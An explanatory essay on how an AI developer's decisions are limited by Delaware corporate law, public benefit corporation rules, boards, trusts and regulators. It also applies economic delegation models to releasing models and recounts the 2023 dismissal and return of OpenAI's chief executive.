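# How far an AI developer's decisions should be limited by its charter, its board and outside authorities

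## Who can limit what an AI developer decides?

AI developers are companies that train large AI models, use them in their own work and sell access to them. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Management makes most operational decisions, such as whether to start a training run, whether staff may use an unfinished model, whether to release it, and which customers may use it and for what purposes. Several bodies outside management also claim some right to direct or limit these decisions, including stockholders, controlling nonprofits and trusts, regulators, courts, and governments that buy the product. In law and economics, a principal is a party on whose behalf someone else acts, and each of these bodies is in that sense an outside principal of the developer.

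People disagree about how far a charter, a board and outside authorities should limit an AI developer's decisions, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what legal force the claims have. OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are Delaware corporations, so the basic rules come mainly from Delaware's corporate statute and the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court.

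### From the owners down to the staff

The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a board of directors in charge of a corporation's business, unless the statute or the company's founding document provides otherwise. Holders of a majority of the voting shares elect the directors and can normally remove them, with or without cause. The board chooses the chief executive, who with the other senior managers hires and directs everyone else. Anthropic described this default arrangement in much the same way in 2023, when it explained why it was departing from it. Managers hold delegated authority, meaning they make the decisions the board has left to them. The Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter makes every such delegation subject to the board's authority, so a board can in principle take a decision back.

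Shareholders' voting power need not match their economic stake. A company may give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and only that class can then remove those directors without cause. A nonprofit or a trust can therefore choose most or all of a company's directors with a modest economic stake or none. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business, and appoints every member of its board, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* (2026). That essay concludes that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, which seems to confuse owning shares with choosing directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board.

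A board has almost complete legal authority over a chief executive, but its practical authority may be much weaker. Arthur Demoulas, chief executive of the New England supermarket chain Market Basket, told the directors that the company had only one boss, resisted their requests for information, and approved about $15 million in employee bonuses without telling them. The board suspended and then dismissed him. Mondaq's *Board Authority Prevails Over Performance In CEO Removal* reports that the Court of Chancery upheld the dismissal in April 2026 and that his excellent financial results were no defence. An earlier board had the same legal power when it dismissed him in 2014, but employees walked out for weeks, customers stayed away, and the company nearly went bankrupt before a buyout put him back in his post, as Mondaq's *There's Only One Boss* recounts.

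### Three documents called a charter

Arguments about AI developers often slide between three documents of very different legal weight, all of which people call a charter.

Corporate lawyers use "charter" to mean the certificate of incorporation, the binding document that creates the company and sets out its purpose and who holds which votes. Anthropic's certificate commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the trust's design. Stockholders, the corporation and Delaware's attorney general can each go to court over a breach of the certificate. In an extreme case, the attorney general can ask the court to revoke it for abuse or misuse of corporate powers, under the Delaware Code's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings*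 (2023).

A published charter, such as the OpenAI Charter, is a public statement of principles that does not by itself give anyone a right to sue. It gains force when a legally binding document adopts it, such as the company's certificate of incorporation, a contract, or an agreement with an attorney general.

The third document is the safety framework, a developer's own policy on which safeguards a model's capabilities require. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company writes the policy and can amend it, so the natural enforcer is the board, which can discipline an officer who ignores it. Outsiders can enforce it only where a statute or a contract gives them the right to.

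### What courts ask of directors

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit rather than their own. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, divides them into the duties of loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith toward the corporation and its stockholders, and forbids them to break the law for profit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves of what is material to a decision and to read critically what management gives them.

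Courts enforce these duties lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted in good faith and with due care, even if the decision turns out badly. Courts usually step in over carelessness only when it amounts to gross negligence, and even then a certificate may excuse directors from paying damages. A stockholder who thinks a model's release was reckless therefore has to show that the directors were conflicted, acted in bad faith, or barely looked at the question. Conflict is the most promising ground. According to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*, in 2026 the court barred Cloudflare, an internet company, from a share restructuring that would have preserved its founders' voting control, because stockholders had a reasonable chance of proving that the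 approving committee had acted to appease the founders.

Directors must also monitor the company's risks. Under this duty, called Caremark after a 1996 Delaware case, they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal and other central risks to their attention, and they must not ignore its warnings in bad faith. A Court of Chancery decision in August 2026 showed how little this demands. A door plug had blown out of a Boeing aircraft in flight in 2024, after two fatal crashes in earlier years, and a federal audit then listed 97 alleged breaches of manufacturing rules. Stockholders sued the directors, and the court dismissed the claim. Yim, Cohen and colleagues explain in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that Boeing's board had committees on safety and compliance, met regularly and discussed the problems. The court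 took the flow of worrying reports as a sign that the reporting system might be working, and treated the choice of how to respond to them as a business judgment.

Courts sometimes allow claims of this kind to proceed. One against the directors of Regions Bank went forward in 2025 because the board appeared to have put off ending an unlawful practice until it could replace the revenue. Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes another, which alleged that a drug company's directors and officers had failed to maintain any proper system for overseeing compliance with drug regulation. By analogy, an AI developer's board runs a legal risk if it never hears about tests for dangerous capabilities, but very little if it hears about them, deliberates and approves the release, unless the release breaks a law. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery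 Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* notes that directors have no discretion to disobey clear legal obligations. A specific statute can therefore rule out a release that a general duty of oversight would leave to the board's judgment.

Investors are also suing Boeing in federal court over what it told the public about its commitment to safety. The suit survived a motion to dismiss, though an appeals court has since removed its class-action status. Even if a safety promise in a published charter can't be enforced, a company that misleads its investors with it may still face liability.

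Under older company law, a court could treat an act outside the purposes in a company's charter as void because it was *ultra vires*, "beyond the powers". Delaware has kept little of this rule. Charters there typically permit any lawful business, so hardly any act falls outside them, and under Delaware Code section 124 an act is not invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to do it. A stockholder may still ask a court to forbid the act, the corporation may recover its losses from the officer or director responsible, and the attorney general may sue to stop unauthorised business or dissolve the company. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Clarifies Ultra Vires Statute* summarises the 2012 ruling in *SEPTA v. Volgenau*, which left directors open to suits for breach of duty but protected completed transactions from some challenges to the company's power to make them. Anyone hoping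 to block a model's release on this ground would therefore have to learn of the release and go to court before it happened.

### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a kind of for-profit company that Delaware has allowed since 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's certificate of incorporation to name at least one specific public benefit. Directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. An ordinary corporation's board may consider those people's interests only as a means of increasing stockholder value. A PBC's board can turn down a profitable release for the public's sake without having to justify the decision as good for stockholders.

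The statute gives the public no claim, because directors owe no duty to the people the stated benefit is supposed to help. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing, and together they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's filing to go public, gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Two per cent of that is about $30 billion, so a listing would reduce the stake needed to sue by a factor of about 15,000.

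Suits to enforce the duty are hard to win, because a director satisfies it if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". No court interpreted these provisions until July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) did so in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* The company, MPower, lends to international students and needed cash urgently. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would raise their holding from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. The final terms priced shares at $2.25, compared with $15.50 in 2021. Owners of more than half the stock wrote to demand a vote, but a special committee of the board approved the deal without one.

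Cook held that directors of a PBC, unlike those of an ordinary corporation, have no duty to pursue only the best price when they sell control. He left open whether courts should scrutinise such a sale more closely than the business judgment rule does. He dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs complained only of a poor search for better offers, which concerned one of the three interests directors must balance, and alleged nothing about how the committee had informed itself on the other two. They had also conceded that the committee's members were disinterested, and had never used their right to inspect the company's records. A better-prepared plaintiff might get further, and this is one trial court's ruling on a financing that did not involve safety. Still, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026)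 is probably right that the ruling leaves boards with significant protection. The balancing duty is better at protecting a board that acts cautiously than at restraining one that doesn't. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the PBC form permits directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public, and gave this as its reason for adding a trust.

### Five kinds of limit

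It helps to sort all these powers by what they do to a single decision.

A stated purpose, such as the one in a public benefit corporation's certificate of incorporation, sets a goal for directors and largely leaves them to judge whether they are meeting it.

An approval right is stronger because the decision cannot take effect until the holder consents. Delaware lets a corporation grant such rights to its stockholders by contract if the contract does not contradict the certificate. MPower's two lenders obtained a veto over new shares, new debt, mergers, and the hiring and firing of managers. Investors' vetoes commonly cover matters like these but not products. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, is unusual because it can directly block an operational decision by halting a release.

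The power to appoint and remove directors gives a trust only indirect control over a company's decisions. Anthropic's trust can replace most of the directors but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the trustees objected to a launch, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and there may not be time to do either before the launch.

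A duty to report doesn't block any decision by itself, but the other powers are of little use without it. The statute requires only that a public benefit corporation give its stockholders a statement on its public benefit every two years, and the company need not publish it unless its certificate or bylaws require it. Anthropic's trustees are entitled to more than this. They get advance notice of certain major actions and, according to Morley and colleagues, have a broad right to request information, though the company may refuse on grounds such as customer confidentiality.

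An outside prohibition is a statute, regulator's order or court injunction that forbids an act regardless of the board's view. The business judgment rule does not protect directors who approve the act anyway.

### Scope creep

Scope creep occurs when management's decisions extend, gradually or without approval, beyond its delegated authority. The clearest form is acting without a required approval, and the Market Basket bonuses are close to a pure example. Such cases are comparatively easy to prove because the board either approved the payment or didn't.

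Managers can also stretch the meaning of a mandate. Suppose a safety framework requires certain tests before "deployment", and managers decide that use by the company's own engineers doesn't count, then that a preview for a few hundred customers doesn't count either. Each reading can be defended, but after a series of them an untested model is in wide use. Courts are poorly placed to correct this because a word like "responsibly" can be read in many ways, and the law defers to the directors' choice among them.

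A developer's mandate can also change. In its tax filing for 2022, OpenAI gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, it gave only the aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic has changed its wording too. Willison (2026) found that the company promised AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" in its 2021 certificate, but referred to humanity's long-term benefit in later versions. A change made by the proper procedure is lawful, but it becomes a form of scope creep when the people bound by the mandate drive the change and the body above them merely accepts it.

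It is unclear whether either example qualifies. The essay in Business Standard argues that the removal of "safely" is a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. One sentence in a tax form is weak evidence for that, particularly since the same essay reports that OpenAI Group's directors must disregard financial considerations on safety and security questions. The essay's narrower point, that it is harder to hold a board to a word that has been removed, is more convincing.

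By default, Delaware law gives a company's management such broad authority that it can decide to release a model outsiders think is dangerous, unless some document or law has reserved that decision to someone else. Much of what critics call overreach is therefore within the authority management already has.

### One release, step by step

The table shows a plausible division of authority when a developer trains and releases a new model. It assumes that the developer is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with its own safety framework, and that a nonprofit or trust elects most of its board. A company's documents or a statute could change any entry.

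| Step | Who decides | Who must be told | Who could say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the training run | Chief executive and research heads, within the board's budget | The board, if the cost exceeds the budget | The board; an investor with an approval right over large spending |
| Use the model inside the company | Research heads | Often nobody outside management | Chief executive; the board, if it knows |
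| Judge test results against the safety framework | The officer whom the framework names | Chief executive; the board, if the framework says so | Chief executive; the board |
| Release the model | Chief executive | The board, if it has asked; the nonprofit or trust, if it has a right to notice | The board; a committee with power to halt releases; a regulator or court, on legal grounds |
| Sell it for a particular use | Sales and policy staff, under the chief executive's rules | The customer, through the terms of use | Chief executive; the board; a regulator, where the law forbids the use |
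| Answer for the results | The board | Stockholders, at least every two years | The nonprofit or trust, by replacing directors; stockholders with enough shares, by suing; the attorney general |

The nonprofit or trust makes none of the decisions in the table. Unless it holds a specific right over releases, its main power comes in the last row, when customers already have the model. Fewer people outside management have to be told about internal use than about any other step. The board could block a decision at every stage before release, but only if it knows about the decision, and most of what it knows comes from the managers it is supposed to check. It could reserve the release decision for itself by a simple resolution, but its members would then be ruling on test results that they understand less well than the staff who produced them.

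## How much discretion should be left to a developer that knows more than its overseers?

Delaware law leaves most operational decisions to management unless they are reserved for someone else. A developer's managers know far more about their models than a trustee, a regulator or a customer does, which is a reason to let them decide. But they also have interests of their own, so there is reason to limit their discretion.

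### Reasons to leave the developer free

The most familiar argument for leaving discretion to the developer is its expertise. The engineers who trained a model have watched it in thousands of tests, while an overseer who writes a rule beforehand has to guess what they will find. A rule requiring ninety days of testing before every release would delay harmless updates, and might still be too short for a model with an unexpected ability to break into computer systems. But knowing what a model can do does not settle how much danger other people should bear. The gap in knowledge is also partly a result of who holds power. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. They argue that real authority depends on who has the information, which in turn depends on who has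 formal authority. An overseer that can never decide anything has little reason to hire people who understand test results.

Speed matters most when something has gone wrong. If a released model turns out to help criminals, the developer may need to withdraw it within hours, and few trusts or ministries can act that fast. This supports letting the developer withdraw a model at its own discretion. The case for letting it release one that way is much weaker, since a few weeks' delay usually means only some lost money and inconvenience. Some releases are more urgent, such as a model that finds software flaws which defenders need to repair quickly. An overseer can allow for such cases by accepting a deadline after which its silence counts as consent, but this also gives the developer a reason to send documents that are too late or too long to be read in time.

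A developer that accepts limits may also lose ground to one that refuses them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, points out that employees who doubt the warnings about AI can move to a less scrupulous company, and investors can move their money. If the careful developer falls behind, its caution may protect nobody. This is a strong objection to limiting a single company, but it is weak if the limits apply to every company, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for industry-wide coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One country's law may not reach a rival abroad, however, so the objection still has some force. Competition also distorts the judgement of unrestricted developers. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, cites *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over alleged psychological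 harm from ChatGPT, as a case in which managers trying to beat a competitor's launch overrode a safety team's request for more testing time.

A regulator can misread the evidence or come to serve the companies it supervises. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, warns of the danger of letting corporations undermine external regulation. Worse, a government that can halt a model on safety grounds could halt one because its answers embarrass ministers. These risks are good reasons to draft powers narrowly, with stated grounds and an appeal to a court, but weaker reasons to grant no powers at all, because a determined government has other ways to compel a developer. Andrew Goldblatt's *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (abstract on LexBlog) lists compulsion by the state among the risks that no private company has the capacity to resist.

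### Reasons to limit it

Managers and staff at AI developers often own shares in them. According to *Amoral Drift*, a sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. People with such stakes receive part of the gain from a bold release but bear very little of the harm if it goes badly. Defenders of discretion reply that self-interest already makes developers cautious, because a disaster would ruin the company too. This is true of harms that the public would quickly trace to the company, but not of harms that are slow or hard to attribute. Nor is it true of harms greater than the company's entire value, because shareholders cannot lose more than they invested.

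The people who bear the harm may also have no vote in the company. Gadinis describes how OpenAI's systems flagged an account for planning gun violence in June 2025. A safety team urged the company to tell the authorities, but its leaders only closed the account, because the danger did not meet their internal test of "credible and imminent". The user carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada in February 2026. The shooting does not prove that the threshold was wrong, since a lower one would also have sent police to harmless people, but the residents of Tumbler Ridge had no say in where OpenAI set it. Seven lawsuits have followed. The prospect of damages may make a developer take account of strangers, but damages come only after the harm, and only to those who can prove what caused their loss.

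According to the argument from legitimacy, a decision that could change millions of lives needs the authority of people whom those millions can vote out of office, even if developers always choose well. Carmakers also impose risks on strangers, but under rules that legislatures wrote. This argument lends little support to oversight by a nonprofit board or a trust. No electorate chose the people who guard the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic, whom Fried and Reiter (2026) call "self-appointed" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*.

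The weight each side deserves depends on how much more the developer knows and how far its aims differ from the overseer's. Economists have a simple model that expresses both as numbers.

### The delegation model

Bengt Holmström set out the problem in 1977. An overseer has to leave a decision to someone who is better informed but wants something different, and cannot use payments to align their interests. The overseer can only choose which decisions to permit.

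Suppose the decision is how much risk to accept in releasing an AI model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overseer's ideal level is t, but only the developer knows t. The overseer knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The developer prefers a somewhat higher level, t + b, where b is its bias. The overseer's loss is the square of the distance between t and the level the developer chooses, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

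With full discretion, the developer always chooses t + b, so the overseer's loss is b². If the overseer instead fixes the level in advance, its best choice is 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, whatever the value of b. Full discretion is therefore better than a fixed level only if b is below about 0.29.

When b is below 1/2, a cap improves on both. As Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, recount, Holmström proved that in this setting the overseer should let the developer choose freely within an interval, which here means anything up to a ceiling. One can find the best ceiling, c, in a few steps:

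1. The ceiling matters only when the developer would otherwise go above it, which happens when t is greater than c − b.
2. In all those cases the developer takes exactly c.
3. The overseer therefore wants c to equal the average value of t in those cases, because the average is the single number that makes squared errors smallest.
4. The cases run evenly from c − b to 1, so their average is (c − b + 1)/2.
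5. Setting c equal to (c − b + 1)/2 gives c = 1 − b.

The same division gives the average loss. When t is below 1 − 2b, the developer takes its favourite level and the loss is b². When t is between 1 − 2b and 1, the developer takes 1 − b, and the error runs evenly from b too high to b too low, which adds (2/3)b³ to the average. The total is b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³, or b² − (4/3)b³.

| Bias b | Best cap | Average loss with the cap | With full discretion | With a fixed level |
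|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.2, letting the developer use its knowledge under a cap cuts the overseer's loss to about a third of the loss under a fixed level. At 0.4, the developer would exceed the cap in four cases out of five if it could, and discretion under the cap is only about a tenth better than no discretion. Removing the cap at this bias more than doubles the loss. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the developer chooses the cap whatever the value of t, so the cap is in effect a fixed level. At that bias or above, the overseer does best to allow no discretion.

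Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that an interval is still the best rule in a more general setting when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, find that with enough disagreement the best rule is discontinuous, so a small change in the facts can produce a large jump in the decision. In some cases the overseer should offer only two levels, such as a full release or none. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that an overseer that does not know b should set a single cap for all developers, rather than offer them different terms, if its losses grow steeply enough with the size of the error.

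### When the assumptions fail

In Holmström's model, the overseer doesn't know the right level of risk but can see the level the developer takes, so it can tell if the developer has broken the cap. An outside body often can't see how much risk an AI developer is taking, especially when staff use a model internally. A cap that nobody can check has no effect on a developer willing to ignore it, so the loss returns to b². At a bias of 0.4, inspection good enough to make the cap effective would reduce the loss from 0.160 to 0.075. A cruder approach is to forbid whatever the overseer can detect, such as any release. If that means a risk level of zero, the average loss is 1/3, which is worse than full discretion even at a bias of 0.5. Poor visibility is therefore a better argument for paying for inspection than for a blanket ban, at least if errors are as mild as they are in the model.

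Melumad and Shibano found that when a decision maker and a better-informed party disagree enough, introducing communication between them helps the decision maker and hurts the informed party. A developer's dislike of a reporting rule is therefore not evidence that the rule is useless. Close monitoring can also discourage managers from sharing the information it depends on. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, model chief executives who take advice from an AI system and so have less need to confide in their directors. Firms respond by making boards less independent so that executives will talk to them, which weakens monitoring. This is a theoretical result about companies in general, but AI developers have better access than anyone to such an adviser.

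The developer may not know the right level of caution either, unless it runs tests. Ball and Gao study this case and find that, if the agent's bias is small, the overseer should cap the agent's choices and also forbid those close to the one it would make without information. Under such a rule, an AI developer that skipped the tests could not make the moderately cautious release it would then prefer. It would have to release something much more cautious or much bolder, which gives it a reason to find out which is right.

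In Holmström's model, the overseer knows that all levels of danger are equally likely, but nobody knows the actual odds for AI. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) look instead for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. Among rules that don't randomize, they find that full discretion is best up to a bias of 1/2, and that no discretion is best beyond it. The cap of 1 − b has the same worst-case loss as full discretion, b², so an overseer can impose it without doing any worse on this test.

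Overseers can do better still by randomising. At a bias of 1/2, they could fix the level at 1/4 with probability one-third and otherwise let the developer choose any level from 1/2 to 1, which reduces the worst expected loss from 1/4 to 3/16. The best rule of this kind always permits a low default level, always forbids the levels just above it, and usually allows some discretion higher up, within randomly drawn boundaries. A regulator would struggle to justify approving releases at random, but forbidding the levels just above the default is more practical. It stops a developer from moving up from its routine in small steps and requires it to show that a case is exceptional.

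Several overseers with different aims can do worse than one. Suppose a trust and a regulator can each veto a release. The trust thinks the right level of risk is t, the regulator thinks it is t − 0.2, and the developer wants t + 0.2. On its own, the trust would set a cap of 0.8. Relative to the regulator's preferred level, the developer's bias is 0.4, so by the same reasoning as before the regulator sets a cap of 0.4. The developer must satisfy both, so the lower cap applies. The trust's average loss rises from 0.029 under its own cap to 0.083, compared with 0.040 if the developer had full discretion. A moderate overseer may therefore prefer full discretion for the developer to a system in which a much stricter overseer also has a veto.

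The result reverses if either body's consent is enough, because the developer will go to the more lenient one. Some principals also want more risk than the developer does. Investors may press for an earlier launch, or a government customer for a use that the developer would refuse. If one body demands a level of at least 0.9 and another forbids anything above 0.8, the developer has no permissible choice and will probably obey the body that can punish it harder. Conflicting demands also let managers blame each failure on an obligation to someone else. Ranking the overseers clearly, or giving each a separate set of decisions, would remove much of this trouble.

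The squared loss treats too much risk and too little as equally bad. Suppose instead that an excess is k times as bad for the overseer as a shortfall of the same size. Raising the cap a little then adds a loss proportional to kb² and removes one proportional to (1 − c)², so the best cap is c = 1 − b√k. For a bias of 0.2, the best cap falls from 0.8 to 0.6 if k is 4, and to 0.2 if k is 16, which leaves the developer no discretion. An overseer may therefore be justified in giving a developer wide discretion over an ordinary product but none over a dangerous one, even if the developer's bias is the same for both.

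Even this version averages losses over many decisions, which assumes that later decisions can make up for a bad one. After an irreversible catastrophe there may be no later decisions to improve, and suing or replacing the directors achieves nothing. Requiring consent before the act is then much more valuable than punishing it afterward. How far this argument applies depends on how likely such a catastrophe is. Experts disagree widely about that likelihood, and the delegation model provides no way to estimate it.

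### Can private governance hold a mission against profit?

For prior consent to guard against the worst risks, someone must be able to withhold it when a great deal of money is at stake. Corporate lawyers disagree about whether a company can create a body of its own that could do this. Tallarita (2023) is doubtful in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*. According to Board Agenda, he argues that once AI had become uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". He accepts that good corporate governance can help during a transition, but thinks only governments can manage catastrophic risks in the long run.

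The Harvard Law Review's chapter describes a slower failure, which it calls "amoral drift", a term borrowed from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. A bidder might offer to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by making it dirty. Each shareholder may prefer the company to stay clean, but sells anyway, feeling little responsibility because one small holding will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control expect this and adopt the dirty strategy first. On this theory the remedy is to take power away from shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so.

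*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI developers that tried to limit shareholders' pressure for profit guarded against the wrong people. These developers pay scarce engineers partly in shares, and the large technology companies that supply their computing power also hold stakes in them. The paper calls these engineers and companies "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and can also cripple the developer by leaving or cutting off supplies. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, in 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft and the board took him back. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off OpenAI's access to Microsoft's servers.

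The employees clearly had bargaining power, but their motive is less certain. They may have wanted to protect the value of their shares, or may have trusted Altman more than the directors who removed him, though the chapter acknowledges that this is speculation. If money was the motive, changing how people are paid might help. A developer could give staff more shares when it meets safety goals, or raise money through bonds that it need not repay if it keeps to its mission. But the chapter notes that safety is hard to measure, some dangers would appear long after a three-year award had paid out, and few investors would buy the bonds. It concludes that citizens who take the dangers seriously should not rely on private arrangements to address them.

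Fried and Reiter agree that mission guardians may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed. In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the attempt to remove Altman nearly wiped out the investors, and several of the researchers reportedly most concerned with safety later left to found competitors.

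They expect any company that installs guardians to copy Anthropic, where a large majority of stockholders can dismiss them. The threat of dismissal would make reckless guardians more careful, but it would also bring back the investor pressure that guardians are meant to resist. The evidence is also thin, since they can identify only three companies whose guardians could override investors. And because guardians are there to put something else before profit, a loss to investors does not in itself show that they failed.

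Gadinis does not think AI governance has to wait for governments. Companies already make the most consequential decisions about training and release. Corporate law limits how they do so, but within those limits it gives boards discretion without guidance on how to use it. Companies fill that gap with internal rules, which legislators may later copy. He argues that the European Union's AI Act largely reproduces the structure of Microsoft's internal system for approving AI products. If so, private governance can shape public rules as well as delay them. This is an advantage if the company's rules are good, but it is a form of capture if they were written to suit the company.

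Goldblatt, in the abstract on LexBlog, takes a position between these. He thinks corporate structure cannot prevent governance failures but can make them visible and costly, which gives outside authorities something to act on. He compares how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to pressure from the US Department of Defense in February 2026, and attributes the difference to their leaders' conviction rather than to corporate form. If he is right, a developer's resistance to outside pressure could disappear with a change of chief executive, even if its certificate of incorporation stayed the same.

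## What happened when people tried to enforce OpenAI's charter?

OpenAI's published charter gives nobody a right to sue, so people who thought the company was abandoning its mission have had to rely on other powers. In November 2023 the board of the controlling nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The attorneys general of Delaware and California then reviewed a plan to end the nonprofit's control, and secured changes to the plan in 2025. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024 and lost at trial in 2026.

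### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 its board created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power, capped investors' returns, and kept control of the subsidiary. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, as it recalled in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. Microsoft invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board.

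中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, describes the dismissal. On 17 November 2023, Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, told him on a video call that he was fired and that an announcement would follow shortly. The board also removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder, as a director. *The Five Days That Shook Silicon Valley* (digidai, 2025) reports that the board's terse public statement cited a lack of candour.

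Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and one of the directors behind the decision, gave more detail in a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). According to TechSpot, she also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said that after she published a research paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

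Toner was a party to the dispute, but others have made similar complaints. *OpenAI #16*, thezvi's commentary on a *New Yorker* investigation, says Sutskever had assembled seventy pages of internal messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not run OpenAI. *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that several witnesses at the 2026 trial also described Altman as untruthful.

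Most of these complaints are about what the board knew rather than whether Altman had the right to make a decision. Management was entitled to release ChatGPT without asking the board, unless the board had reserved decisions about product launches for itself. False information about safety processes is more serious, because directors who rely on it can't tell whether the company is keeping to its mission. In *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, Toner said the basic reason for her vote was that the directors had concluded they could not trust Altman and were not getting the information they needed to do their job.

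Four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to take him back. Almost all of OpenAI's employees had supported him, and he had spent part of that time on what Fortune (2025) calls a "brief stint at Microsoft". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return, although she had raised concerns with the board about how he managed the company. Sutskever signed it too. Most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal then left the board. Toner later said that a company lawyer had used an "intimidation" tactic to pressure her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

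OpenAI added five independent directors in the following months. It also adopted a stricter policy on conflicts of interest, set up a whistleblower hotline, and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer's seat on the board, which Microsoft gave up in July 2024. A review of the affair ended in March 2024 with an announcement that Altman and Brockman would continue to lead the company. The hotline and the new policy may help a future board learn about problems sooner, but they would not help it survive another staff revolt.

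### Why the dismissal did not last

The board had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but nobody had to go to court to reverse its decision. The dismissal could last only if enough employees, investors and suppliers kept working with OpenAI without him, and the board could not make them do so.

Some observers blame the board's silence. A reader commenting on thezvi, a newsletter that covered the affair closely, argued that explaining the dismissal would have been much less likely to destroy the company than saying nothing, which left people to speculate and side with Altman. Toner has said the directors prepared in secret because they were sure that Altman, if warned, would do everything in his power to undermine the board before it could act. This is a good reason for secrecy before the vote but a much weaker one for saying so little afterwards.

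Others think that no board could have prevailed. The board could not run an AI laboratory without the employees, whatever their motives for backing Altman. They had valuable shares at stake, though OpenAI told California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for the claim that money explains why they backed him. They could also move to Microsoft together, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for its computers. Altman fought back from his house in San Francisco, where he set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" and, by his own account, spent more than twelve hours a day on calls.

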